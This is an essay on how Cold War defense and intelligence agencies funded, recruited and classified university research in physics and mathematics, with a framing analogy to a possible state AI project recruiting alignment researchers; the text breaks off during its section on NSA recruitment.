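# How secret Cold War programs drew in academic scientists and changed university fields, and what this suggests for AI alignment research

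## How university scientists came to do secret work

During the Cold War (about 1947 to 1991), American defense and intelligence agencies hired university scientists, paid for much of their research and kept some of the results secret. Some fields lost scientists to restricted laboratories. In other fields, scientists stayed on campus but came to study what the Navy or Air Force needed to know.

Something similar could happen to alignment research, a field that did not exist during the Cold War. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A government might one day set up a state AI project, in which it owns or directs the development of the most capable AI models and keeps much of the work secret. It would then want to recruit alignment researchers, and it might restrict access to part of what the rest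 of the field studies.

### From wartime contracts to permanent patrons

Before the Second World War, research was a sideline for American universities, and much of it concerned farming. Douglass (1999), in *The Cold War, Technology and the American University*, puts organized research at 4.8 percent of all spending in higher education in 1939. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, which organized weapons research as the country prepared for war, began giving many of its largest projects to universities instead of to industry or the government's own laboratories. Killian (1982), a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had seen the change firsthand, called this decision revolutionary in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran the program, spent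 more than $330 million on over 800 contracts with nonprofit institutions, mainly universities. MIT's radar laboratory alone drew staff from 69 academic institutions.

Most of these scientists did not want to stay in secret work. By Killian's account, they hurried back to campus in 1945, and most of the secret projects closed. Federal funding continued, though. In 1945 it covered 83 percent of all research in the natural sciences, according to Douglass. Vannevar Bush, the director of the wartime agency, argued that the government should keep paying because companies would invest only in research that promised quick returns.

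Several agencies took up the job. The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, was the first, and it paid for open research in many fields. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, call the military, and this office in particular, the leading source of support for academic science just after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over the atomic bomb program and its laboratories in 1947. The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, made and broke codes. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) joined the Pentagon in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik had frightened Congress, and paid for research too speculative for the armed services. According to R&D World, a five-year political fight over who should control American science delayed the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, until 1950. Its first full-year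 budget was only $3.5 million.

For comparison, more than a dozen federal agencies together sent over $150 million to universities for contract research in 1950, and 13 institutions took over 85 percent of the contracts. Douglass also reports that in 1955 the federal government paid $169 million for research at universities and another $180 million for laboratories that universities managed for it, such as Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was developed. By early 1957 the figures were $229 million and $240 million. So slightly more than half of the money went to the managed laboratories, though not all of those were secret. These sums cover every federal agency, so the military share was smaller. For the end of the period, *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, from the activist magazine Science for the People, put the Pentagon's basic research funds at over half a billion dollars a year, though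 the armed services' own laboratories controlled some of that money.

A dominant patron is a funder that pays for so much of a field that the field cannot easily do without it. In 1950, a physicist or oceanographer who disliked taking military money had few other sources of funding.

### Classification and clearance

Classified research is research whose results the state restricts by law to people it has cleared to see them. An official classifies the information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage its release would do. To read it, a scientist needs both a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a work-related reason to see it, called the "need to know". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was stricter about nuclear weapons and made information about their design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, wherever that person worked.

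Security checks reached even scientists with no military secrets to keep. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *How the Cold War shaped science* reports that radiation geneticists at Brookhaven, a Long Island laboratory that did mostly open research, needed FBI clearance. It also recounts a 1954 talk by Lloyd Berkner, who headed the association of universities that ran Brookhaven. Berkner accepted that some research had to be secret, but tried to spell out the harm secrecy could do. He imagined a scientist who hears a colleague present work that a classified project has already done or refuted, but cannot say so. He imagined another who knows from classified results that a government policy is mistaken and criticizes it in public, but looks like a crank because the reason is secret. These hypothetical cases show how secrecy could cause harm, but not how often it did.

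### The routes into secret work

Secret work could reach a university scientist in five ways.

The simplest way into secret work was to take a job at a government agency. A mathematician could leave a university for the NSA and do research there full time, mostly for readers within the agency.

A scientist could instead join a contract laboratory, which the federal government paid for and a university or nonprofit ran. The University of California managed the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and, later, Livermore. Johns Hopkins kept its wartime Applied Physics Laboratory, and MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defense. The universities employed the staff of these laboratories, who could not publish much of their work.

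Consulting let professors do secret work without giving up their university posts. The best-known example is JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists. Since 1960, its members have spent part of each summer on problems, many of them classified, that government agencies bring to them.

Many more scientists came into contact with the security agencies through unclassified grants, especially from the Office of Naval Research. Grant holders published freely and chose their own students, including foreigners. Killian called the arrangement "benign sponsorship". Nobody had to sign a secrecy agreement, but the agency still decided which proposals to fund.

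Finally, restrictions could reach scientists who had never sought secret work. In the early 1980s, the Defense Department considered requiring recipients of its research funding to submit manuscripts in certain sensitive areas to the government before publication. In this process, called prepublication review, an agency reads a paper and may ask for it to be changed, delayed or suppressed.

Sources disagree about how much of the secret work happened on campus, but there was more than Killian suggested. He wrote that practically all universities banned it after the war and that the big secret laboratories were mainly off campus. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's account, classified research at American universities grew rapidly in the early 1950s. The historian Stuart Leslie, whose 1993 book on MIT and Stanford is the subject of the essay *Science policy and the Cold War*, lists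 Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, which was on campus, among the new military laboratories. Many universities were evidently still doing classified research when protests against the Vietnam War ended it.

### The 1982 report and the rule that followed

By 1980 the government had begun to worry more about scientists talking than about stolen blueprints. Its older controls covered hardware and plainly military documents, but according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the new proposals extended to some scientific communication and some foreign visitors. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, gave a speech on the conflict between science and security that started a wide debate. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for a study, and the physicist Dale Corson, a former president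 of Cornell University, chaired it.

Corson's panel looked at secret intelligence as well as public evidence, and wrote a classified version of one part for readers with clearance. It concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, and that universities and open scientific communication had played only a minor part. It also found the export laws poorly suited to controlling scientific communication, because Congress had written them for goods and researchers could not tell which conversations they covered. The panel still accepted some limits on openness. As Science for Peace summarized the proposal, a narrow "grey area" of sensitive fields would remain, with milder consultation procedures than the Pentagon wanted.

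The Reagan administration went further towards openness than that in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to product development or a company's private research. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control of federally funded work, the funding agency must use classification. It must decide whether to classify the work before awarding the money, and review it periodically afterwards. On paper, then, scientists may publish any such work that is not classified.

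The last clause of NSDD-189 makes an exception, allowing other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone. A few months later *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the statutes clause a loophole, and pointed out that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive did not mention any need for caution in controlling unclassified information. The worry was reasonable, because a statute later restricted unclassified university work on satellites, as the clause allowed. In 2001 the university association COGR confirmed that NSDD-189 remained in force, but complained that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites, under different export rules.

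The directive still stands in 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, uses the directive's definition of fundamental research in its rules for screening research proposals. The new limits apply to research partners rather than results. Universities may not use the department's money for fundamental research with any institution on a set of blacklists, which include many Chinese entries, but a foreign co-author alone is not grounds for refusing a grant. The department also ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. In October, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that institutions were cutting those ties.

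The principle is also under pressure. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* argues that calling research fundamental makes it easier to exploit without making it harmless. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) aims to speed up clearances for experts outside government and roll back over-classification that keeps them out. It lists "interpretability and control" of AI, which are branches of alignment research, among the technologies critical to national security. Easier clearance would open more of the secret work to professors and make them easier to recruit.

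### Three effects, and a missing comparison

Secret programs can change a university field in at least three ways, which are easy to run together.

Drain is a loss of researchers, or of their working time, from open university research to secret work. Examples include a mathematician who resigns a chair to join the NSA and a physicist who spends every summer on secret work. Reshaping is a change in the questions, methods, instruments or teaching of a field that stays in the universities. A dominant funder can cause it through open grants, without any secrecy. Closure of data means keeping measurements or results from researchers without clearance, who could otherwise have built on them. One of these can happen to a field without the others. For example, the Navy could double the number of oceanographers in universities and still keep its best charts of the sea floor secret.

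Judging whether military money harmed or helped a field requires knowing how the field would have developed without it, and nobody observed that. Suppose a field starts with 1,000 university researchers, and an agency pays to train 600 more and then hires away 300. The universities end up with 1,300. That is 200 fewer than if a civilian funder had trained 500 and hired none away, but 300 more than if no civilian funder had come forward. The number of researchers who left therefore doesn't show whether the field gained or lost overall.

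Admirers and critics of the system both rely on a guess about what Congress would have paid for in a more peaceful world. Killian credited the Defense Department with a major part in American world leadership in open science. Leslie held that in many disciplines the military "set the paradigm for postwar American science", which the essay on his book takes to mean that it pushed research in directions universities would not otherwise have chosen. Both may be right, but the guess is hard to make because agencies picked fields that already looked promising, and these might have flourished anyway. Secrecy also makes it harder by hiding part of the evidence, since discoveries that stay classified are left out of any count of what a field achieved.

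Comparing fields can partly separate the effects of secrecy from those of dependence on one patron. If secrecy was harmful, the more secret fields should have fared worse, and if dependence was harmful, fields should have suffered when the money stopped. Physics, mathematics, cryptography, oceanography, geodesy and seismology are useful to compare because they differ in how secret the work was and in how it ended. The agencies chose these fields for their usefulness, so they are not a random sample.

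Physicists received vast sums, much of it for open research, and did their secret work in contract laboratories and as consultants. The NSA hired mathematicians to work in secret, and still does. Cryptography, the study of codes, was almost entirely secret until outsiders rediscovered much of it in the 1970s. Oceanographers published a great deal of Navy-funded research, but the Navy withheld some of the best data. Geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape and gravity, grew large with support from secret missile and satellite programs that later stopped supporting it. The government funded seismologists to help detect Soviet nuclear tests, and they could do much of that work openly.

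## Physics: military money, secret consulting and the classroom

After the Second World War, physicists were credited with the atomic bomb and radar, and officials who called for more scientists in the following years usually meant physicists. By the early 1950s, defense and nuclear agencies paid for nearly all basic physics research at American universities, and the physicists published most of it. A much smaller group of well-known professors also advised the Pentagon in secret, usually while keeping their university posts.

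### The wartime drain

Physicists left the universities quickly during the war, and most returned almost as quickly afterwards. Before the war, American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year, according to Optica, the American optics society. The number then fell steeply. David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, explains that the armed forces drafted some graduate students, while others left for the radar project, the Manhattan Project (which built the atomic bomb) or one of dozens of smaller military projects. After 1945, by Optica's account, the annual number of doctorates doubled every 1.7 years and reached about 500 by 1951. An official count in Physics Today is slightly lower, at 358 doctorates in 1950, 443 in 1951 and 511 in 1955. By either count, universities were awarding more than twice as many physics doctorates within five years of the war as they had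 before it.

The number of doctorates is an indirect measure of the drain, because it reflects students who didn't finish but not professors who left. The historian Finn Aaserud's *Interview of Norman Kroll* (1986) gives one student's view of a department in those years. Kroll, a theorist, finished a master's degree at Columbia in 1943. Two secret projects were under way in the physics building, one on materials for the atomic bomb and the other on radar with very short wavelengths. Kroll joined the radar project before he had taken a course in quantum mechanics, and he received his doctorate five years later.

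Kroll thought that people his age who had gone to Los Alamos benefited more from the war than he did. They worked on problems closer to modern physics, alongside many strong theorists. So some young physicists returned to the universities better trained than they would have been if they had stayed in a half-empty department.

Demand for physicists continued after 1945, and headcounts probably understate how much it took away from basic research. *Research and National Security* (White, 1950), a report on a forum about science and security, observed that the people most wanted for applied projects were often those best prepared to do basic research. *Physics, physicists, and security* (Phelps and Pollard, 1956) said that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had gone to national security, in one way or another, for 15 years.

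### Did military money change physics?

The historian Paul Forman made the best-known case that military money changed physics. For *Behind quantum electronics* (1987), he compiled extensive statistics on American physics. As Kaiser summarizes the results, funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of World War II. The military share of funding for academic physics research rose from 96 percent in 1949 to 98 percent in 1954, even though the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between. Forman argued that the money had turned physicists toward devices and techniques that their patrons could use. Physicists went on calling the work fundamental, he wrote, when it had "merely instrumental significance to their military patrons".

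Both percentages include Atomic Energy Commission money as military funding, although the commission was legally a civilian agency. Besides making nuclear weapons, it paid for most of the big particle accelerators of the 1950s, which physicists used to discover new particles. Leaving the commission out would lower Forman's percentages, but Kaiser gives no breakdown to show by how much.

The Atomic Energy Commission's open grants were also a way to recruit physicists, and it built accelerators partly to keep nuclear physicists on hand. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) cites a July 1951 commission memo that based the number of accelerators on the number of physicists. If five physicists made an effective team, then N physicists needed N/5 accelerators, or about two new ones a year for as long as the international situation stayed the same. In 1948 the commission's scientific advisers had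 seen a scientific need for only one accelerator of the most powerful kind, but the commission overruled them and built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. Of the physicists who finished doctorates with the commission's support in 1953, 75 percent took jobs with it.

In *Cold war and hot physics*, his 1990 reply to Forman, Daniel Kevles agreed that the defense agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, and added that the Korean War permanently raised federal research spending. But he rejected the idea that the money had lured physicists away from a truer physics they would otherwise have pursued. In his view, physics is what physicists do, and there is no ideal version to compare it with. Physicists had also helped build the system that paid them, as government advisers on new weapons.

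Forman's percentages cannot settle this, because they show only who paid for the research, and the military also funded nonmilitary work. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, half of the Office of Naval Research's research money went to such work, mostly at universities.

Forman has better evidence in quantum electronics, the field named in his title. It grew out of the maser, which uses molecules to amplify microwaves, and the laser, which does much the same with light. Charles Townes of Columbia, who invented the maser, told Aaserud (1987), in *Interview of Charles H. Townes*, that he arrived at the idea while serving on a Navy committee on very short radio waves. The Air Force later gave him a contract to work on masers at higher frequencies. Around the same time, according to a history of the laser in Physics Today, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organize a conference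 on the technological uses of this kind of physics. So military agencies were influencing what physicists met to discuss, as Forman held. But Townes remembered accepting because the conference was mainly scientific, it interested him, and his friends and students would take part. His interests and the Navy's overlapped so much that it is hard to say which steered the other, and this favors Kevles.

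Kevles's argument also has a weakness. If physics is whatever physicists do, no amount of military money could count as distorting it. Historians can still ask whether the content of physics changed, and whether it changed most where the pressure was greatest. Kaiser tried to find out. He calls Forman's analysis "dollar determinism" because it goes straight from budgets to ideas and leaves out what universities did with the money, which included training many more physicists.

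### The "manpower" boom and the crash

Physics enrollments grew in two waves. After the war, the GI Bill and other changes brought more than two million veterans to American colleges, according to Kaiser (2012), and enrollments rose in nearly every field. A 1954 article in Physics Today attributed part of the growth in physics to publicity about devices physicists had invented for the armed forces. Then the growth stopped. Harmon (1962), in *Physics PhD’s…whence…whither…when?*, found that the number of doctorates had stayed at about 500 a year for most of the 1950s. Military agencies paid for nearly all academic physics research in those years, so research money alone evidently did not keep the number of new physicists growing.

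Kaiser has used archives to trace the origin of the second wave. In the 1950s two Soviet émigrés trained as engineers, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, published thick books about Soviet technical education. The CIA secretly paid part of the cost, but the books were public. Both men warned against simply comparing numbers of graduates, and Korol refused to print Soviet and American enrollments side by side. Many Soviet engineers became administrators, their courses were extremely narrow, and by 1960 more than half of Soviet students were taking extension or correspondence courses.

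Politicians and journalists took a single ratio from DeWitt's tables, which showed the Soviet Union graduating two to three times as many students a year in engineering and applied sciences as the United States. Intelligence officials repeated it in briefings, and it came up often in Congress. Kaiser went back to the tables and found that "applied sciences" meant agriculture and health, and that the total left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Removing agriculture and health and adding the natural sciences and mathematics shrank the Soviet lead by a factor of 10, to roughly a tie.

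When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, leading physicists saw an opportunity. The Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the satellite as a pretext for training more scientists, although notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi or some of his colleagues did not believe there was a real shortage. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, quoted the ratio in a radio address, though he had penciled questions on his typescript about where the number came from and how it was computed.

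In September 1958, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over a few years for education in subjects that Congress considered useful for defense. The act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years. Annual physics doctorates rose from about 500 in 1960 to some 1,600 in 1970, which Optica describes as faster growth than in any other field. The number of physics departments that awarded doctorates doubled during the boom. Most of the students it drew were white men. Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16 percent in the 1930s to 4 percent in the 1950s.

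Then the jobs disappeared. The American Institute of Physics ran a service that matched new physicists with employers. Kaiser gives its figures:

| Year | Students registered | Jobs on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 |

The table leaves out employers who recruited in other ways, so the real odds were probably better than 1 job for 20 students. Still, a swing that large in eight years cannot be a quirk of the register. Kaiser names several causes that coincided. The government stopped deferring the draft for graduate students. An internal Pentagon audit, finished in 1969, concluded that putting students through physics doctorates was a poor investment if they were not doing defense work. Large deficits led to cuts in both military and education spending. All fields shrank to some extent, but none as fast or as far as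 physics. Physics had grown to a size that depended on a few federal budgets and had no other source of funds when those budgets tightened, so secrecy had little to do with its decline.

### How large classes changed quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light, predicts experimental results very accurately, but it has puzzled physicists from the start. It gives only probabilities for what will happen, and it is unclear what counts as a measurement or what the theory implies about things that nobody is measuring. In the 1930s American professors taught these puzzles along with the calculations. Doctoral students at Caltech kept shared notebooks, which survive for 1929 to 1969, about the questions professors asked them in oral exams. In the 1930s these questions covered topics including the role of the observer and the nature of physical explanation. By the early 1950s,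 students were complaining in the notebooks that they had wasted time on paradoxes. One advised later students to memorize and rehearse the stock problems.

The puzzles had not been solved, since physicists outside the United States were still working on them. Kaiser suspected that class size caused the change. A professor can discuss the meaning of a theory with a dozen students and read their essays, but with 40 students it is far easier to set calculations and mark the answers right or wrong.

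To test this, Kaiser collected lecture notes, most of them unpublished, from first-year graduate courses in quantum mechanics at American universities in the mid-1950s. He found each course's enrollment in registrars' records and professors' papers, and calculated how much of the notes dealt with interpretation. The courses he classed as philosophical averaged 12.7 students and devoted 12.8 percent of their material to interpretation, while those he classed as pragmatic averaged 39.3 students and devoted 2.6 percent. Kaiser cautions against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

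Kaiser and his assistants then went through all 6,261 problems in the 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics that American physicists published between 1949 and 1978. While enrollments were rising, around 10 percent of the problems asked for an answer in words. In textbooks published soon after enrollments crashed, the share reached almost 50 percent. Stanford's physics department, overwhelmed by the number of students, had used a true-or-false general exam for almost 20 years. After its entering classes shrank by more than half in about two years, it rewrote the exam so that 40 percent of the questions were essays.

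Kaiser also checked two other explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that physicists who had spent the war building things had lost patience with philosophy. Some probably had, but he found veterans of Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the radar laboratory who went back to their universities and taught quantum mechanics much as professors had in the 1930s. The second was that employers wanted physicists who could calculate, but the style of a department's course was not correlated with where its students found jobs.

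The lecture notes alone are weak evidence that class size shaped how professors taught. Philosophically minded professors may have put off students who wanted to calculate, or may have preferred to work in small departments, in which case teaching style would explain class size. The textbooks and exams are stronger evidence, because they show that the style changed soon after enrollments did, in the same country and, at Stanford, in the same department. But much else was changing around 1970, including what students expected of their professors.

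Kaiser's comparison with other countries helps separate the effect of class size from that of military money. In Western Europe, where enrollments put little pressure on physics departments after the war, textbooks kept their long sections on philosophy, which American reviewers called excessive. But Western European physicists also had much less American military money, so that contrast could support Forman as well as Kaiser. Britain and Canada are a better test, because their physicists did not depend on the American agencies either. Enrollments and textbooks there both followed the American pattern, so class size probably mattered in its own right.

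The pressure also affected research. In the mid-1950s, Berkeley's physics department refused tenure to R. H. Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. Reports in the file described him as a productive researcher and an effective teacher. His colleagues objected that his kind of work did not yield thesis topics, and that the department had too many doctoral students to keep a professor who couldn't supervise his share.

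This change happened without any secrecy. The government paid for more physicists than departments could teach in the old way, and departments adapted. No official asked physicists to stop discussing what quantum mechanics means. The change was reversible, at least in teaching, since essay questions returned within a few years of the crash.

### The consultants who helped found nonlinear optics

Few professors advised the Pentagon in secret, but they included some of the best physicists in the country. Their work on lasers is the clearest case of secret consulting that contributed to a field of open research.

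Nonlinear optics is the study of how light behaves when it is strong enough to change the material it passes through. Ordinary light is too weak to change air or glass, so doubling a beam's brightness as it enters also doubles its brightness as it leaves. A powerful laser beam does change the material, which may then alter the light's color, focus it or scatter it.

Physicists first demonstrated a laser in 1960, and many defense officials hoped it would become a weapon against nuclear missiles. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advised the Pentagon under contract, studied the idea. A pulse strong enough to destroy a warhead would have to travel through miles of air without tearing the air's atoms apart or losing its energy. IDA's consultants on the problem included Townes, Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, Keith Brueckner and Kroll. In *Insiders and outsiders*, a doctoral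 thesis on arms control experts, Wilson (2014) argues that these men founded nonlinear optics while doing calculations and experiments for classified studies.

In 1959, while his group at Columbia was trying to build the first laser, Townes agreed to interrupt his university career and spend two years in Washington as IDA's director of research. He told Aaserud that Sputnik had convinced him the government lacked good technical advice, and that he would not have gone to a purely governmental or industrial organization. IDA had unusual power at that time. Its staff worked in the Pentagon and in practice decided which research to fund. Officials signed the papers but were too few to do the work themselves.

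The Pentagon could be careless about what it made secret. In 1959, Gordon Gould, a former Columbia student, and his company asked the Pentagon's research agency ARPA for money to build a laser. Townes and Arthur Schawlow had already published the idea. According to Optics & Photonics News' *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*, ARPA sent the proposal to reviewers as an unclassified document and then classified the project. The proposal did not mention laser weapons, but Gould later said in an interview quoted by Optica that the colonels were "just too eager to believe" in ray guns.

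Kroll's military consulting led to both classified and open research. In 1967 he led a summer study on lasers in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Military sponsors wanted to know what happens to a very powerful beam in the atmosphere, and the physicists heard briefings, worked on the problem together and wrote a thick report. Some of Kroll's papers on the subject were classified. But how intense light scatters in a gas is also a general question in physics, and the same study led him to publish on it in *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. In 1972 he and Kenneth Watson published a paper there on how intense laser light ionizes air, which also came directly from a question about weapons. Other physicists took up some of this work without having seen the secret reports.

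Some useful work went unpublished, and secrecy was not the only reason. In a 1974 study, Kroll showed that the free-electron laser, which makes light from a beam of fast electrons, could be understood without quantum mechanics. He wrote to the device's inventor but published nothing, and a year or two later another group published the same result. Kroll blamed his laziness and his snobbery about applied physics. He also said that defense scientists kept repeating the same work because many projects never reached a proper end. For example, physicists thoroughly studied lasers for missile defense in the 1960s, and the Reagan administration revived the idea in the 1980s.

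In his 2015 article on these consultants, Wilson finds "patronage" too simple a word for what they did, because it suggests that a patron decides what it wants and pays scientists to deliver it. Townes helped decide what the Pentagon should fund, and he and his colleagues also did the secret calculations and wrote the open papers. In Wilson's view, the field came from a small circle of people who knew each other well and moved easily between secret and open discussions, rather than from government contracts or the new technology alone. Access to both discussions also gave them an advantage over other physicists, who saw only the published work.

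Wilson's word "founded" is a slight overstatement. Hecht notes in *Lasers and the Growth of Nonlinear Optics* that two Russian physicists had observed a nonlinear effect in 1926, and that one of them, Sergey Vavilov, used the term "nonlinear optics" in 1944. In March 1961, Peter Franken was listening to talks on lasers at an optics conference when he saw what such intense light might make possible. That year his group at the University of Michigan sent red laser light through a quartz crystal and got ultraviolet light out. Many histories of the field begin with this experiment. Nonlinear optics would very likely have emerged without missile defense, but IDA's consultants contributed much of the theory and a strong interest in what powerful beams do in air.

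The close circle became a problem when the public needed independent advice. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles, partly with lasers. The American Physical Society asked Bloembergen, by then a Nobel laureate for his work in nonlinear optics, to lead a study of whether the beam weapons could work. The study was supposed to be completely independent, but AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018) points out that most of the group's members worked or consulted for organizations that the program funded. Few experts on the subject had no such ties.

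### JASON

Many of the laser studies took place within JASON, the physicists' summer advisory group. JASON began as a way to recruit younger physicists as government advisers. Those who had advised the government since the war, such as Rabi and Robert Oppenheimer, were getting older, and there was no regular route for younger ones to replace them. After a trial study in 1958, officials offered the physicist John Wheeler a full-time post to continue the work, but he turned it down. According to Townes, Wheeler felt a strong duty to help the government but could not bring himself to give up physics so completely. JASON let people like Wheeler advise the government in the summer without giving up their careers. Townes helped to set it up at IDA, which paid the members and arranged their security clearances.

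JASON's members could refuse the problems that agencies brought. The group chose its own members, growing from about 20 at first to more than 40 by the end of the 1960s, and might ask those who contributed too little to leave. *JASON past present and future* (2017) estimates that half to three quarters of its studies are classified.

It is hard to tell how much open physics research was lost to JASON. Kroll, a member for about two decades, told Aaserud that he valued the wider range of problems the work introduced him to. He said it may also have taken something away from his research in pure physics, where he had done less than he had hoped, but he suspected that he would have felt the same without JASON and saw no way to tell. A historian is unlikely to estimate the loss any better by adding up the summers that members spent on JASON. At its largest in the 1960s, some 40 physicists worked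 for JASON for part of the year, while American universities were producing more than a thousand new physicists annually. This was a small share of the field's working hours, but the members were among the most able people in the field, which is the point White had made in 1950.

The Vietnam War made life much harder for JASON members. In 1966 they drew up a plan for a barrier of sensors and mines to stop North Vietnamese troops and supplies from moving south. The public learned of it in 1971 from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war. Science for the People complained that members kept up a public image as esteemed professors while helping the Pentagon with work they were "not free to answer" questions about. Protesters confronted them at conferences and on campuses. Kroll recalled that the group's attitude to the war was also annoying its sponsors.

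A few members resigned, some because they objected to the war and others because they could not stand being hated. In 1973 JASON left IDA and, after about three months in which it did not exist, joined SRI, a contract research institute in California. The official reason for the move was that IDA had too many employees, but Kroll suspected that this was partly a pretext and that IDA's president was glad to be rid of a troublesome group.

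It is hard to say how independent such advisers could be. Members had tenure, so they could give unwelcome advice, and Kroll described reports that found expensive proposals plainly wrong. Wilson is more skeptical about the elite advisers who promoted arms control, some of whom belonged to JASON. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) describes his 2025 book, in which he argues that these advisers "wore a progressive face" but ended up protecting the military establishment they hoped to restrain. Both accounts may be true, since an adviser can reject a bad weapon without questioning whether the country needs a new weapon.

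### The campus revolt and the Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s, students and some professors wanted military research off campus. At MIT their main target was the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. Demonstrations continued through November 1969, and Cambridge police clubbed some protesters. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory but decided to separate from the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973.

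At Stanford, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969. The university then ended classified research on campus, and in 1970 it gave up control of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a large contractor with many Pentagon projects. JASON moved to SRI in 1973.

The protesters got secret work out of the universities, but they didn't stop it. Draper went on designing missile guidance, and SRI went on working for the Pentagon. It became harder for professors and students to join this work, because they now had to take a job or a consultancy with an outside organization instead of walking across campus to a secret laboratory.

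Senator Mike Mansfield thought that civilian agencies should pay for civilian science, and in late 1969 Congress adopted his amendment to the bill authorizing military spending for the next year. The Mansfield Amendment allowed the Pentagon to pay only for research with a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. A year later Congress weakened the rule to require only a potential relationship. Science for the People credits the antiwar movement with preparing the way for the amendment. But the Pentagon's own auditors had reached a similar conclusion in the same year for reasons of cost, so the military might have cut its open-ended grants anyway.

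The amendment was hardest on the military funding that academics had objected to least. Weapons research easily passed Mansfield's test, but open-ended grants for basic physics, which the Office of Naval Research had given with few conditions for more than 20 years, now needed a military justification. Program managers and physicists learned to write these justifications. Physicists who could not had to compete for civilian money when Congress was cutting budgets and the job market had already collapsed.

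## Mathematics and the National Security Agency

Most mathematicians need no accelerator or laboratory, so they could do without Pentagon grants more easily than physicists could. But the NSA needs mathematicians, because making and breaking codes is largely mathematical work, and it kept recruiting from university mathematics departments after the Cold War ended. Mathematics is therefore a good field in which to look for the simplest form of drain, where a researcher takes a secret job and stops publishing.

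### Is the NSA the largest employer of mathematicians?

Articles about mathematicians and the NSA often say that it employs more of them than any other organization in the United States. The agency itself made this claim on a web page archived in 2008, and it still claimed to be the largest employer of "mathematicians and mathematical statisticians" in a vacancy notice that was online in 2026. Others have broadened the claim. Michael Harris and Allyn Jackson, who introduced *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* (2014) in the journal of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), wrote that people often call the NSA the largest such employer in the world.

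*Breach of Trust* (Bohannon, 2015), an article in *Science*, reports that the NSA has tens of thousands of staff, but outsiders cannot verify how many are mathematicians. Even the agency's total budget is secret, and estimates run from $8 billion to $25 billion a year.

The claim also depends on who counts as a mathematician. Under the 2026 notice, people with a bachelor's degree in physics, engineering or computer science can apply if they have taken 24 credit hours of advanced mathematics, or about eight courses. A university would not usually call such a person a mathematician, and a bank or software company might employ hundreds of people with the same training under other job titles.

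The claim can still be roughly checked. In 2013 Samuel Rankin, who directed the AMS's Washington office, estimated that the NSA hired 30 to 40 mathematicians a year, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Shrug over the NSA Hacking*. If they stayed for 20 years on average, the agency would have 600 to 800 mathematicians at any time. A large university mathematics department has around 100 permanent faculty. So the claim is plausible, although the 20-year average is a guess and a university system with many campuses might employ nearly as many.

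### How mathematicians join

Many mathematicians join the NSA by applying for a job. New recruits must pass a background investigation and a polygraph test. They spend three years in a training program, mostly in six-month postings that they choose. The agency's needs change with technology, and in April 2026 it advertised, in NSA's *Applied Research Mathematician / Generative AI* (2026), for people who know the mathematics behind generative AI.

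The NSA starts recruiting long before anyone applies for a job. Bohannon reports that its experts give talks in schools and judge science fairs, and that the agency helps to pay for mathematics clubs and summer camps. It has a full-time representative on campus at 55 universities. Harvey Davis, then its head of human resources, told Congress in 2002 that early contact with students made the agency more likely to employ them. He added that it was "locked in with key professors who make decisions at the universities". The agency also has summer programs for older students, and professors who are US citizens can spend a sabbatical there.

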